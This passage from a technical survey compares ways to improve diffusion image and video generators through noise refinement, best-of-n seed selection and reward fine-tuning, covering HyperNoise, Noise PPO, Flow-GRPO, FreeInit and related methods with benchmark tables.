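- If it divides the entries into pairs and rotates each pair by 0.1 radians, the penalty is again about 82. But rotated Gaussian noise is still Gaussian noise, so the true divergence is zero.

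The penalty therefore measures how far each noise moves, whereas InitNO's penalty measures how unusual the noise becomes. But for small corrections that are roughly linear in the noise, the true divergence lies between zero and about twice the penalty. A small penalty is then enough to keep the output near the Gaussian distribution, and the bound of 88 is far too pessimistic.

As written, the loss also allows only small corrections. One extra unit of reward justifies a correction of length at most √2 ≈ 1.4, while SD-Turbo's noise has a length of about 128. A correction this small can still matter if it points in the right direction. In the earlier linear model, moving every noise by 1.4 towards higher scores raises the average score by 1.4 standard deviations.

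#### From noise to images

The penalty applies to the noise, but users care about the images. The data-processing inequality connects the two. If two distributions pass through the same function, their KL divergence can't increase, because processing can't make two sources easier to tell apart. The frozen generator is such a function, so

KL(new images ‖ ordinary images) ≤ KL(q ‖ p₀)

and a small departure in the noise guarantees a small departure in the distribution of images. This holds for the true divergence and only approximately for the penalty used in training. The inequality also doesn't rule out verifier exploitation, which can occur even with the small divergence of best-of-n.

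According to Eyring and colleagues, control theory for fine-tuning full diffusion models leads to the same target noise distribution when the generator has only one step. They also cite outsourced diffusion sampling (Venkatraman and colleagues, 2025), which has a similar target and samples from reward-tilted distributions for arbitrary generators. They see their own contribution as applying the idea at scale, with several generators and prompts the refiner had not seen.

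#### The network and its training

The refiner reuses the generator's own network through low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each large weight matrix W and adds to it a product B · A of two much thinner matrices. With the default rank of 128, B has 128 columns and A has 128 rows. Training changes only A and B, so the graphics card holds one copy of the generator for both refining noise and generating images. The refiner also inherits the generator's ability to use prompts. Networks that didn't inherit this ability had difficulty learning it from limited data.

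B starts at zero, so every added product is zero. The researchers also remove the frozen weights of the refiner's last layer, and the output at the start is therefore exactly f = 0. The generator makes its usual images at this point, which stabilizes training. Each training step then works as follows:

1. Draw a random noise and a prompt.
2. Run the network with LoRA to get the correction f.
3. Run it without LoRA to make an image from the corrected noise.
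4. Score the image, compute the loss and update A and B.

The researchers trained the network on about 70,000 prompts from Pick-a-Pic and two collections of compositional prompts, making about 25 passes through them on six H100 GPUs.

#### Results

The table shows GenEval scores for the one-step generator SANA-Sprint. Best-of-50 and ReNO use the same rewards and 50 generator runs per image.

| Method | GenEval | Time per image |
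|---|---|---|
| One image | 0.70 | 0.2 s |
| Fine-tuning the generator with LoRA | 0.67 | – |
| HyperNoise | 0.75 | 0.3 s |
| Best-of-50 | 0.79 | 15 s |
| ReNO | 0.81 | 30 s |

HyperNoise achieved a little under half of ReNO's gain in a hundredth of the time, and more than half of the gain from best-of-50. If benchmark gains grow in proportion to the expected best score, HyperNoise is about as useful as choosing among six seeds. This rough estimate suggests that the method has a clear advantage when a user can wait for only one or two images.

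SD-Turbo and four-step FLUX-schnell also improved, but less than with ReNO. SD-Turbo's score rose from 0.49 to 0.57, compared with 0.63 for ReNO, and FLUX-schnell's rose from 0.68 to 0.72, compared with 0.76 for ReNO. On SANA-Sprint, position accuracy rose from 0.41 to 0.51 and counting accuracy from 0.64 to 0.71, while colour accuracy fell slightly.

LoRA matrices of rank 64 gave the same score as rank 128, but rank 16 reached only 0.71 and rank 8 brought no gain over the original generator.

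#### Fine-tuning with the same reward

Fine-tuning SANA-Sprint's own weights for the same rewards lowered its GenEval score from 0.70 to 0.67 and produced visible artifacts. With four denoising steps, the fine-tuned generator scored 0.62, compared with 0.73 for the original. Lower ranks didn't fix this. The score was 0.68 at rank 64 and 0.59 at rank 8.

Eyring and colleagues showed the problem more clearly in a simpler experiment that rewarded redness, defined as the red channel minus the average of green and blue. They trained on 30 prompts and tested on four others, such as a parrot and a train. Fine-tuning made the images redder, but they stopped looking like the requested objects and their ImageReward scores fell sharply. HyperNoise also made the images redder, with little loss in ImageReward.

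The comparison is uneven because only HyperNoise has a penalty for leaving the ordinary distribution. The researchers consider the matching penalty for a one-step generator too hard to compute. They also used the same learning rate for both methods in the main test, although fine-tuning needed a lower one in the redness test to avoid collapsing to pure red images. A lower rate or stopping earlier might have improved the fine-tuned generator. The results show that unrestricted fine-tuning easily exploits the rewards, but they don't show that all fine-tuning does.

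### Learning a noise distribution by reinforcement

HyperNoise needs a differentiable reward and a gradient through the generator. *A Minimalist Method for Fine-tuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Miao, Poupart and colleagues, 2025) avoids both with Noise PPO. This method uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm that needs only the score of each attempt.

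The trained network reads the prompt and outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for every entry of the noise. The starting noise is then μ + σ · z, where z is an ordinary Gaussian draw. Training repeats these steps:

1. Draw noises for a set of prompts and generate the images.
2. Score each image with a weighted sum of the aesthetic predictor, PickScore and HPSv2.
3. Subtract the score that a second network expects for that prompt. The result, called the advantage, is positive if the noise did better than usual.
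4. Make noises with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, but limit how much the probabilities can change in one update.

The loss also includes the KL divergence from standard Gaussian noise. Each entry follows a normal distribution, so this divergence has an exact formula and the method doesn't need HyperNoise's approximation. Another term rewards randomness, which discourages the network from always choosing nearly the same noise.

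Miao and colleagues trained the network for about 20 hours on one A100 processor, using 10,000 prompts and a four-step latent consistency model (LCM). On the 3,200 prompts of the HPSv2 benchmark, the average HPSv2 score rose from 27.61 to 27.84. On PartiPrompts, a set of 1,632 varied prompts, PickScore rose from 21.89 to 22.00 and the aesthetic score from 5.86 to 5.88. These gains are small, and the three scoring models also supplied the training reward, so none of the metrics was held out from training.

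Noise PPO also scored higher overall than several fine-tuning methods, but this is weak evidence for Noise PPO. The fine-tuning results mostly come from Stable Diffusion 1.5, and the LCM already beat them in total score without any change to its noise.

Noise PPO applies the same μ and σ to every noise sample drawn for a prompt, so it can make a useful layout more common but can't repair a fault in a particular sample. NPNet, NoiseRefine and HyperNoise take the noise itself as input and can adapt their corrections to it.

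#### Fewer gains with more steps

The advantage of Noise PPO was largest at low step counts and shrank as the number of denoising steps grew. Miao and colleagues explain that many steps gradually reduce the influence of the starting noise. HyperNoise shows a similar decline on SANA-Sprint:

| Denoising steps | GenEval without HyperNoise | GenEval with HyperNoise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
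| 2 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| 8 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| 32 | 0.71 | 0.72 |

The decline doesn't seem to apply to every generator. NPNet was trained on images made in 10 steps, yet it raised SDXL's ImageReward score by 0.07 at 50 steps and 0.13 at 100. SDXL is an ordinary many-step generator, while the LCM and SANA-Sprint are distilled models meant for a few steps. LCM sampling usually adds fresh noise between steps, which would weaken the starting noise's influence in the way Miao and colleagues describe. HyperNoise also learned its corrections from one-step images, so they may suit longer runs less well.

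One version of Noise PPO kept its lead in aesthetic score at every step count. Its output weights were initialized randomly instead of at zero, so the noise it produced differed from a standard Gaussian even before training. It had the highest aesthetic score on PartiPrompts (5.96), but its HPSv2 score there barely improved. It may have learned a general shift in style, which would be easier to preserve over many steps than a precise layout.

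### What per-image search still does better

A refiner doesn't check its output and can make some images worse, as happened in *Golden RPG*. Generating one image from the original noise and another from the refined noise, then keeping the better one, would remove this risk, but it requires at least one more full run and a verifier. By comparison, a search that keeps the original image among its candidates can't return an image that scores lower than the original.

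Search can also switch to a new verifier at once. A refiner has the reward built into its training, so a user who wants legible text instead of attractive pictures needs a new network. Training HyperNoise took about 1.75 million generated images, as many as ReNO generates for 35,000 final pictures. Each training example also runs the refiner forwards and backwards, so the refiner may not save compute overall until closer to 70,000 pictures. A service that makes millions of images would reach that point quickly, but an individual user might not.

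#### Unseen prompts and other generators

The refiners work on new prompts. HyperNoise's training and test prompts didn't overlap, although many of the training prompts were about objects and attributes, which GenEval also tests. On DPG-Bench, a benchmark of long, detailed prompts, HyperNoise raised one-step SANA-Sprint's score from 77.6 to 79.2. Eyring and colleagues think the reward models limit the gain there, because these models read fewer than 77 tokens (roughly, words or parts of words) and can't judge the rest of the prompt.

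Transfer between generators is harder to predict. Without retraining, the SDXL version of NPNet raised the ImageReward score of SDXL-Lightning, a four-step distilled model, from 0.59 to 0.73 on GenEval's prompts. On DreamShaper, a fine-tuned version of SDXL, it raised the score by only 0.02 at 50 steps, while a version trained on 80,000 pairs from DreamShaper raised it by 0.09. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the SDXL version on 600 pairs for Hunyuan-DiT, a diffusion transformer, and the score on Pick-a-Pic rose from 0.91 to 1.01.

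#### Diversity

A refiner may push every seed for a prompt towards the same kind of picture. Eyring and colleagues tested HyperNoise on SANA-Sprint by generating images from 50 seeds for each of GenEval's 553 prompts. HyperNoise raised the average similarity of the images' DINO features from 0.780 to 0.825 and lowered LPIPS, which estimates how different two images look, from 0.608 to 0.592. Both measures show a loss of diversity, though the researchers describe diversity as broadly unchanged.

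ReNO had the opposite effect on diversity with SD-Turbo and SDXL-Turbo. No test compares the two methods' diversity on the same generator, so the difference may come from the generators. Another plausible explanation is that a trained network makes similar corrections for all seeds, while a separate optimization follows its own path from each starting point.

NPNet's training data provides some evidence that predicted noise makes images for the same prompt more alike. Zhou and colleagues made new noises from 100 random ones for each of several prompts and found that the changes formed a tight cluster for each prompt. Adding nearly the same pattern to every noise would make the layouts more similar. Zhou and colleagues state that NPNet doesn't harm diversity, but they don't measure it among images for the same prompt.

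*A Noise is Worth Diffusion Guidance* claims that NoiseRefine produces more diverse images than guidance and cites the Inception Score, but guidance has the higher score in the paper's own table. The Inception Score is also computed across a collection of prompts, so it can't show whether different seeds give different pictures for one prompt. In the paper's corgi pictures, the layouts after refinement do vary with the original noise.

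## Seed selection compared with preference fine-tuning

Seed selection leaves the generator unchanged and discards most of the images it makes. Fine-tuning changes the generator's weights so that a single image is more likely to score well. Both can use the same reward model, so developers can choose between using extra compute on every image and using it once, in advance, for training.

### How tuning works

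Wallace and colleagues introduced Diffusion-DPO, which fine-tunes the generator on pairs of images that people have compared, without a separate reward model. Training adds noise to both images and measures the generator's error in removing it. It then adjusts the weights so that this error, relative to that of a frozen copy of the original generator, improves more for the preferred image than for the other.

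Reinforcement learning instead scores images that the generator makes during training. Flow-GRPO, a common method for flow models, repeats these steps:

1. Generate a group of images for one prompt with a stochastic sampler. The public checkpoints for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium used groups of 24.
2. Score the images, subtract the group's average and divide by its standard deviation.
3. Make the denoising steps that led to above-average images more likely, and the others less likely.
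4. Apply a penalty for moving away from the original generator, based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence.

With GenEval's own detector as the reward, Flow-GRPO raised the GenEval score of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 0.63 to 0.95. Bhatnagar (2026), in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, notes that selection raised the score of another generator, SANA 1.5, from 0.81 to 0.96, but this took 2,048 images per prompt.

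In theory, tuning with a KL penalty and HyperNoise both target the tilted distribution. In practice, tuning may do better than seed selection when the original generator rarely makes the desired image. If a prompt succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, using a perfect verifier to choose from 16 images raises the success rate to only 1.6%, while tuning might make most attempts succeed.

### What each can reach

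*What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) tested how much of Flow-GRPO's gain was already available from the original generator. The original and tuned generators each made 32 images for each of GenEval's 553 prompts, using the same seeds. The last column shows how many of the original generator's images a perfect verifier must choose from to match one image from the tuned generator.

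| Skill | Original, one image | Original, best of 32 | Tuned, one image | Original images needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 84% | 100% | 98% | 4 |
| Two objects | 50% | 99% | 95% | 10 |
| Counting | 55% | 99% | 94% | 8 |
| Colours | 71% | 96% | 89% | 5 |
| Colours of two objects | 37% | 90% | 79% | 8 |
| Position | 16% | 69% | 94% | more than 128 |
| All prompts | 51% | 92% | 91% | 31 |

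The scores are lower than the published ones because Zhang and Liu required the exact number of objects, while GenEval's official rule accepts extra ones.

For five of the six skills, tuning mostly made the model succeed more often where it already sometimes succeeded. Choosing among eight images with the detector used in the reward recovered about 90% of the gain on these five skills, but only 41% on the sixth, position. The overall figure of 31 images is misleading because no single skill needs close to that many.

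The original generator failed all 32 attempts at each of 31 position prompts, such as "a cup left of an umbrella", while the tuned generator succeeded 93% of the time. In 128 attempts per prompt, the original drew both objects 28% of the time, but only 5% of those images were arranged correctly. After tuning, 98% of the images with both objects were arranged correctly.

According to Zhang and Liu, tuning can improve a position prompt that never succeeds because all prompts share the same weights, so successes on other position prompts teach the generator to follow words such as "left of". The prompt's own images all fail the position check, and even with a 1% success rate, 79% of groups of 24 images would contain no success. The results fit this explanation. After tuning, position prompts succeeded 91–97% of the time regardless of how often they had succeeded before, while on the other skills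 the prompts that had been hardest stayed hardest.

This benefit takes a lot of training. In Zhang and Liu's runs, training on up to 26,000 images helped about as much as one extra attempt per prompt. Previously unsolved prompts about position began to succeed only after training on spatial relations with 44,000 to 78,000 images, first for objects that appeared in training and later for others.

### Selection with a practical verifier

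A perfect verifier is not available in practice. Bhatnagar therefore compared the same Flow-GRPO checkpoint with best-of-n using InternVL3.5-8B, a general vision-language model, as the verifier. The 398 test prompts were new but followed GenEval's wording. An image counted as correct only if a different vision-language model and an object detector both accepted it.

Best-of-16 selection with the original model was 9.3 percentage points less accurate than a single image from the fine-tuned model. With a perfect verifier, about 7.5 images from the original model would have been enough to match the fine-tuned model, so much of the shortfall came from choosing the wrong image.

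The size of the gap depended on the judge. When people checked the images, it was 5.5 points in one round and 6.5 in another. In the first round, the gap was almost twice as large when measured with the detector, and the vision-language judge showed no gap. The detector missed more correct images from the original generator than from the tuned one. The vision-language judge was similar to the verifier and accepted more of the verifier's mistakes. A study that relied on either automated judge alone could therefore favour the wrong method.

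Position again made the biggest difference. For the four-fifths of prompts that didn't specify a position, best-of-16 was about as good as tuning. On those prompts, a person looking through the original generator's images found a correct one among the first three about as often as a single tuned image was correct. When prompts did specify a position, a person found a correct image among eight for only 52% of them, while a single tuned image was correct for 92%. One person per prompt looked through the images in order, which may have slightly favoured the original generator.

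Some of the original generator's remaining failures were on prompts it could solve, but only rarely. With 128 attempts per prompt, the tuned generator solved 20 prompts that the original missed and missed three that the original solved. When given 1,024 attempts per prompt, the original solved half of those 20.

### Same reward, different methods

Few reinforcement learning papers include a best-of-n baseline. Bhatnagar found one such comparison for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, in which a single image from the tuned model matched or beat best-of-n selection, even though the selection used the evaluation metric. A concurrent study by Wang and Ying found that the advantage of tuning shrinks or reverses as n grows. That study also used the evaluation metric as the verifier, so its results show what perfect selection could achieve.

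*Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models* (Shin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on SD-Turbo, all with the LAION aesthetic predictor as the reward. Their method, NPO, trains a small flow model to turn ordinary starting noise into noise that produces higher-scoring images. It leaves the generator frozen and doesn't need a reward gradient.

| Method | Aesthetic score | Time per image | Relative cost |
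|---|---|---|---|
| One image | 6.09 | 0.06 s | 1 |
| Best-of-32 | 6.57 | 2.51 s | 44 |
| ReNO | 6.52 | 2.42 s | 43 |
| NPO | 6.46 | 0.15 s | 2.6 |

NPO achieved 77% of the gain from best-of-32. If the scores are normally distributed, that is about what best-of-11 would achieve.

Fine-tuning SD-Turbo or SANA-Sprint directly with Flow-GRPO brought little or no improvement in one-step generation. With four steps on SANA-Sprint, it raised the target reward, but ImageReward and image diversity fell substantially. HyperNoise also did better than direct tuning on SANA-Sprint. These results may not apply to generators with many steps, because Flow-GRPO relies on random changes between steps and a one-step generator has none. The cost table gives no held-out score or diversity measure for best-of-32, so it doesn't show whether selection avoided the same side effects.

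Su and colleagues used one reward model for both selection and reinforcement learning, but mostly with different generators and settings. Best-of-50 selection with FLUX-schnell scored 78.1% on GenEval, while Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium scored 61.5% after 50 iterations of reinforcement learning. These scores can't be compared because the reinforcement learning run used a deliberately weak setup, with 10 steps and no guidance. The study still shows that a verifier with better visual understanding helps both approaches. Their reward model improved GenEval scores by an average of 4.0% in selection and 5.5% in reinforcement learning.

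One close comparison comes from simulated robot control. Zhang and colleagues, who developed the depth-first search for images, combined an existing diffusion model with an existing model that scores actions. Their search averaged 86.1 on a standard set of movement tasks, while QGPO, which trains an additional model to guide the same kind of generator, averaged 86.6. The search also used gradients, so the result is weak evidence about best-of-n alone.

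### When tuning becomes cheaper

Suppose selection needs n generations for each finished image, a tuned generator needs one, and tuning costs as much compute as C generations. For m finished images, selection costs n·m and tuning costs C + m. Tuning is cheaper once

m > C / (n − 1)

This comparison makes sense only if both methods give equally good images. Bhatnagar calculates that 1,000 GPU-hours of training pay for themselves after about 134,000 prompts compared with best-of-16. This implies a C of about 2 million generations, which gives the following break-even points:

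| Images per prompt in selection | Break-even for 1,000 GPU-hours of training |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2,000,000 prompts |
| 4 | 670,000 |
| 8 | 287,000 |
| 16 | 134,000 |
| 32 | 65,000 |

A user with 1,000 prompts would use about 7.5 extra GPU-hours on best-of-16, far less than the 1,000 GPU-hours needed for training. A service that handles a million prompts a day would save that much compute within a few hours by using the fine-tuned model instead. The formula isn't useful for position prompts because no practical n gives equal quality.

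The result can also change if the verifier is slow, which adds compute time to selection, or if training runs fail or the reward changes, which raises C. If someone has already published a suitable checkpoint, C is close to zero for the user.

Tuning can also reduce the compute needed for each image. DiffusionNFT, another reinforcement learning method, produces a generator that works without classifier-free guidance, which halves the compute per image. The break-even is then C/(n − 0.5), which is a third lower than before for n = 2 but only slightly lower for n = 16.

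### Is selection safer?

Ma and colleagues argue that search is safer than fine-tuning because it doesn't change what the generator has learned. They cite work by Clark and colleagues in which extensive tuning for the aesthetic score or CLIPScore made the generator collapse to a single kind of high-scoring image. In their own searches, Ma and colleagues saw a small shift in style but no collapse.

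This argument is stronger for best-of-n than for methods that optimize the noise freely, which can leave the generator's usual range. Even best-of-n can favour images that the scorer overrates, and it reduced variety in Ma and colleagues' ImageNet tests.

#### Drift after tuning

Tuning affects every prompt, including those unrelated to the reward. In an example from Su and colleagues, a generator tuned with HPSv3 was given a prompt for a flat vector logo on a white background and produced a photorealistic portrait on a black background.

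*DiT-Air* (2025) tuned its generator with HPSv2 on the 2,000 prompts where the generator scored lowest. HPSv2 sometimes gave very high scores to poor images, so training was stopped early. The final generator had fewer structural faults and followed prompts better.

A KL penalty is the usual safeguard against reward exploitation, but the evidence on it is mixed. In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026) found that the penalty mainly slowed the exploitation. When runs with and without the penalty reached similar rewards, their images had similar faults. With GenEval as the only reward, for example, the generator drew the right objects but simplified or left out the background.

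Adding HPSv2.1 and CLIPScore as rewards worked better. In tests without guidance, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium scored 0.20 on GenEval before tuning, 0.98 after tuning on GenEval alone and 0.92 after tuning on all three rewards. Example images had richer scenes after tuning on GenEval and a preference reward together. Reward exploitation still appeared if training continued long enough, so Liang and colleagues also recommend stopping early. The gain from 0.20 overstates the benefit to users, because the untuned model scores 0.63 with ordinary guidance.

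Zhang and Liu's results are more favourable to regularized tuning. With a KL penalty, only one of the 553 GenEval prompts lost more than 10 percentage points in accuracy, and none of the 24 prompts that the original model always got right fell below 96%. However, GenEval can't detect a missing background or a repeated style.

The penalty can also protect an answer that the reward wrongly rejects. For the prompt "a purple bear", the original generator drew a purple toy, which GenEval's detector classified as a teddy bear and marked wrong. The generator tuned with the penalty still drew toys. Tuning without the penalty raised the score by producing bears that the detector accepted, but they were always in one pale style, and a user might have been happy with the toy.

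#### Variety

In principle, neither approach has to reduce the variety of correct images. If a verifier only accepts or rejects images, and selection picks at random from the accepted ones, correct images keep their relative frequencies. The same is true of the tilted distribution that fine-tuning aims for, if all correct images get the same reward. Variety falls when the scores also favour some correct images over others, or when training doesn't reach the tilted distribution.

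Zhang and Liu explain that training may fall short because when Flow-GRPO rewards an image, the network also changes its output for similar noises, so many seeds can produce nearly the same picture. They therefore predict that images from the same prompt will vary less wherever accuracy rises. The fairest test would compare the variety of best-of-n with that of a tuned generator at the same reward, but none of these studies does this.

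### Selecting from a tuned generator

Ma and colleagues also applied best-of-n to a version of SDXL fine-tuned with Diffusion-DPO, using prompts from DrawBench. Each final image took 40 function evaluations, and the search used 1,280, enough for 32 candidates.

| Generator | Aesthetic score | CLIPScore | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 5.56 | 0.73 | 22.39 |
| SDXL with DPO | 5.59 | 0.74 | 22.54 |
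| SDXL with DPO and search | 5.66 | 0.76 | 23.54 |

Search added 1.00 to PickScore, compared with 0.15 from DPO, so selection still helped after tuning. The gap is partly due to the test, because the search chose images by their average rank on the same three scores used to evaluate them. Ma and colleagues don't report search on the original SDXL, so it is unclear how much DPO adds when search is also used.

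Bhatnagar's results give better evidence that the two methods combine, because the verifier was different from the judges. Selection improved the accuracy of both the Flow-GRPO generator and the original. The possible gain is smaller when tuning has already made most images correct. At 94% accuracy, six images in 100 fail, and a second attempt can fix most of them only if the failures are random and not concentrated on a few prompts.

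Tuning can also produce a tool for later search. Liang and colleagues train a second network during reinforcement learning to predict the final reward from a partly denoised latent. After training, the gradient of this prediction can steer each denoising step towards a higher reward. This steering improved the images further without more training, but it changes the whole denoising path, not just the starting noise.

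### Training on selected images

Developers can also use selection to create training data, so that the generator learns to produce in one attempt what previously took n:

1. Generate n images for each training prompt.
2. Keep the image with the highest score.
3. Fine-tune the generator on the kept images with its ordinary denoising loss.
4. Repeat with the tuned generator if more improvement is needed.

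Li and colleagues used a simple version of this when they fine-tuned a model on images from reliable seeds. The reward doesn't have to be differentiable, and training doesn't have to backpropagate through the whole denoising process.

*Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (2025) gives a mathematical basis for this approach, which it calls GRAFT. The paper proves that fine-tuning on images kept by rejection sampling maximizes a reward with a KL penalty, the same kind of objective that reinforcement learning often uses. Best-of-n shows why. If F(x) is the share of ordinary images that score lower than x, and ties are negligible, the distribution of selected images is proportional to

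p(x) · F(x)ⁿ⁻¹ = p(x) · exp((n − 1) · log F(x))

This is a tilted distribution whose reward is (n − 1) · log F(x). The reward depends only on an image's rank among others for the same prompt, so one extreme score has limited influence. In the paper's text-to-image tests, GRAFT and a variant that shapes the distribution of partly denoised images both outperformed policy-gradient methods, the family that includes Flow-GRPO.

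Repeated rounds of selection and fine-tuning can save a lot of compute. If F is the chance that one image scores below a given level, the chance that four independent images all do is F⁴. If the generator learned this best-of-4 distribution perfectly, choosing the best of four new images would give (F⁴)⁴ = F¹⁶, the same as best-of-16 from the original generator. Three rounds would match best-of-64 with 12 generations per training prompt instead of 64. Real training is imperfect, and each round also strengthens the verifier's errors, so the actual gain should be smaller.

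For future work, Zhang and colleagues suggest a similar approach, expert iteration, which would train on the results of a more powerful search. A stronger search could supply correct examples for prompts on which best-of-n almost never succeeds, but the generator would also learn from any incorrect examples that the verifier accepted.

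## Choosing the starting noise for video

A video generator's starting noise has a time axis as well as height and width. AnimateDiff, an early open video generator, starts from 4×16×64×64 = 262,144 random numbers to make 16 frames at 512×512 pixels, 16 times as many as Stable Diffusion uses for one picture of that size. The frames also have to be consistent, so a jacket that is red in the first frame should still be red in the last.

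Each candidate video also takes much longer to generate than an image. *LatSearch* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports 77 seconds on an A100 GPU for 33 frames with the 1.3-billion-parameter version of Wan2.1. At that speed, best-of-64 would take about 82 minutes per prompt. The verifier must also judge motion, which an image reward model can't do if it scores the frames one at a time.

### The initialization gap

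Stable Diffusion's training noise keeps a faint trace of the real picture. Wu, Si and colleagues (2023), in *FreeInit*, found the same fault in video generators trained with Stable Diffusion's noise schedule. At the highest noise level, the ratio of video power to noise power at a given frequency is

α_T / (1 − α_T) · (power of the video latent) / (power of the noise)

where α_T is the small weight that training still gives to the real video. The frequencies here cover time as well as space, so the lowest ones describe large areas that change slowly from frame to frame. For clips from UCF-101, a collection of human-action videos, the ratio at the lowest frequencies was above 1. The video was therefore stronger than the noise there.

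Neighbouring frames of a real video look alike, so the traces of them that remain after noise is added in training are also alike, and the network can learn to rely on this. Ordinary starting noise is independent in every frame. Wu and colleagues call this difference between training and generation the initialization gap and blame it for flicker and unnatural motion. Starting generation from a real video with added noise gave them more consistent frames than starting from ordinary noise. Replacing 80% of the high frequencies in this noisy video hardly changed the output.

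### FreeInit

No real video is available during ordinary generation, so FreeInit uses the generator's own output:

1. Draw Gaussian noise ε and generate a video latent x₀ with the DDIM sampler.
2. Add noise back to the highest training level: x_T = √α_T · x₀ + √(1 − α_T) · ε. This uses the same ε as before, because new noise would disturb the middle frequencies.
3. Apply a three-dimensional Fourier transform to x_T and to a fresh Gaussian draw η. Multiply the first by a filter H, which is close to 1 at low frequencies and close to 0 at high ones, and the second by 1 − H.
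4. Add the two, transform back and generate a new video from the result.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with the new video, always adding back the original noise ε from step 1.

Each repeat keeps the coarse content of the previous video and regenerates the detail. Most of the improvement depends on the fresh high frequencies. On AnimateDiff, the average DINO similarity between the first frame and the later ones rose from 85.2 to 92.0 with the full method, but only to 86.8 without step 3.

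The table shows results after four repeats. Dynamic Degree comes from VBench, a set of automatic tests for video, and is the percentage of videos with motion above a threshold. It was 76.8 for the real UCF-101 videos.

| Generator | Frame similarity, plain | With FreeInit | Dynamic Degree, plain | With FreeInit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnimateDiff | 85.2 | 92.0 | 97.0 | 75.3 |
| ModelScope | 88.2 | 91.1 | 80.5 | 68.6 |
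| VideoCrafter | 85.6 | 89.3 | 92.6 | 83.3 |

FreeInit reduced motion in every case. With AnimateDiff and VideoCrafter, the amount of motion became closer to that of real videos, and some of the lost motion was probably flicker. With ModelScope, it became less like that of real videos. In a user study with 42 participants, FreeInit won 82–84% of the votes for overall quality.

The first repeat improved consistency the most, because the noise had contained no trace of a video before then. One repeat, which doubles the number of denoising steps, also gave more consistent frames than a single run with five times the usual steps. Wu and colleagues don't compare FreeInit with generating two videos and keeping the better one. They recommend two or three repeats. Repeating can make small, fast objects disappear, as happened to the water drops in a video of a swaying rose.

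### Faster refinement

Step 3 also makes the noise slightly weaker than Gaussian noise. Where H is ½, each of the two arrays contributes a quarter of its power, so the sum has about half the normal power. This may be why FreeInit sometimes produces overly smooth frames. *FreqPrior* (2025) proposes a filter designed for Gaussian noise and reports that its refined noise has almost exactly the covariance of Gaussian noise, but the method still needs extra sampling.

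In *FastInit*, Bai, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a network to predict FreeInit's result in a single pass. They ran FreeInit on about 150,000 prompts for each of two generators and saved the noise before and after. One branch of the network splits the noise into patterns along channel, time, height and width, plus a smaller array that combines them. It then weakens the parts that look like random detail. A second branch takes the prompt as input and restores detail that the first one lost. Generating a video with AnimateDiff took 42.38 seconds with neither method, 42.47 with FastInit and 210.96 with FreeInit.

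FastInit matched or beat FreeInit on most measures. On ModelScope, VBench's subject consistency score was 89.6 for the plain generator, 92.8 with FreeInit and 93.5 with FastInit. Bai and colleagues leave Dynamic Degree, which measures motion, out of their VBench results, but they report a score for how much a time-lapse video changes. That score rose from 0.45 to 0.48 on AnimateDiff and from 0.38 to 0.43 on ModelScope, so the extra consistency doesn't seem to come from making the videos more static.

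Their results also raise doubt about whether FreeInit's first repeat improves subject consistency. The run labelled as FreeInit's first iteration has exactly the same five scores as plain AnimateDiff, so it is apparently the run before any refinement. The second iteration, which would then be the first repeat, left subject consistency unchanged at 95.8, and the third raised it to 97.0.

#### A paired test of a refiner

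NPNet, the refiner that learns from pairs of noises, gave small gains on images. In *Does Semantic Noise Initialization Transfer from Images to Videos?*, Jing, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a similar network for a VideoCrafter-type generator. They used 100 VBench prompts with five seeds each and changed only the starting noise. For each prompt, they averaged the scores over the seeds and took the difference between refined and ordinary noise. This removes the large differences between prompts, which can hide a small effect.

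The main metric was VBench's temporal style score, which Jing and colleagues treat as a measure of flicker and jitter. It rose from 0.0770 to 0.0787 (95% confidence interval for the gain: −0.0007 to 0.0042). Chance alone would produce a difference this large about 17% of the time. Average aesthetic quality fell from 0.638 to 0.635 and imaging quality from 0.715 to 0.708.

The study doesn't rule out a modest benefit, because the interval extends to a gain of about 5%. But it casts doubt on other small gains, such as FastInit's improvement of about 3% in temporal style on AnimateDiff, for which Bai and colleagues give no confidence interval.

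Jing and colleagues also compared the changes that refinement made to the noise for different seeds of one prompt. The changes had an average cosine similarity of 0.20 on VideoCrafter and 0.63 on Open-Sora 2, another video generator. The greater variation between seeds on VideoCrafter may make the changes harder for a network to learn. The quality test covered only VideoCrafter, so it is unknown whether refinement would work better on Open-Sora 2.

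### Selecting seeds by attention

Kim and Kim (2025), in *Model Already Knows the Best Noise*, select a seed without generating every video or using a reward model. Their method, ANSE, looks for noises to which the generator's attention layers respond consistently. It randomly masks parts of the attention calculation, so the same noise gives several slightly different attention maps. The score, called BANSA, adapts a measure of disagreement from active learning:

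(entropy of the average map) − (average entropy of the individual maps)

Entropy is low when attention is concentrated in a few places and high when it is spread out. Suppose attention is all on the left in one masked map and all on the right in another. Each map has zero entropy, but their average has an entropy of log 2, so the score is about 0.69. If attention is divided equally between left and right in both maps, the score is zero. BANSA therefore penalizes disagreement between the maps rather than how spread out the attention is.

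ANSE keeps the seed with the least disagreement and uses only selected layers to save time. Kim and Kim report better quality and prompt alignment on several generators, with little extra computation. However, this score would not detect when a generator is consistently wrong.

### Search during denoising

*Scaling Image and Video Generation via Test-Time Evolutionary Search* (2025) introduces EvoSearch, which first evolves a population of starting noises and then evolves the partly denoised videos at later steps. It can therefore repair a video whose starting noise was only partly good. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, EvoSearch used populations of six, three and three and evolved the partial videos at steps 5 and 20. It took more than ten times as long as generating a single video, in part because it decodes many complete videos to score them.

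Zhao and colleagues' own method, LatSearch, scores the partial latents directly:

1. Draw one noise and make six related candidates by mixing it with fresh noise, keeping the result Gaussian.
2. At steps 10, 15 and 20 of 50, score each candidate for visual quality, motion quality and match to the prompt.
3. Turn the scores into probabilities, draw as many times as there are candidates, and keep every candidate drawn at least once.
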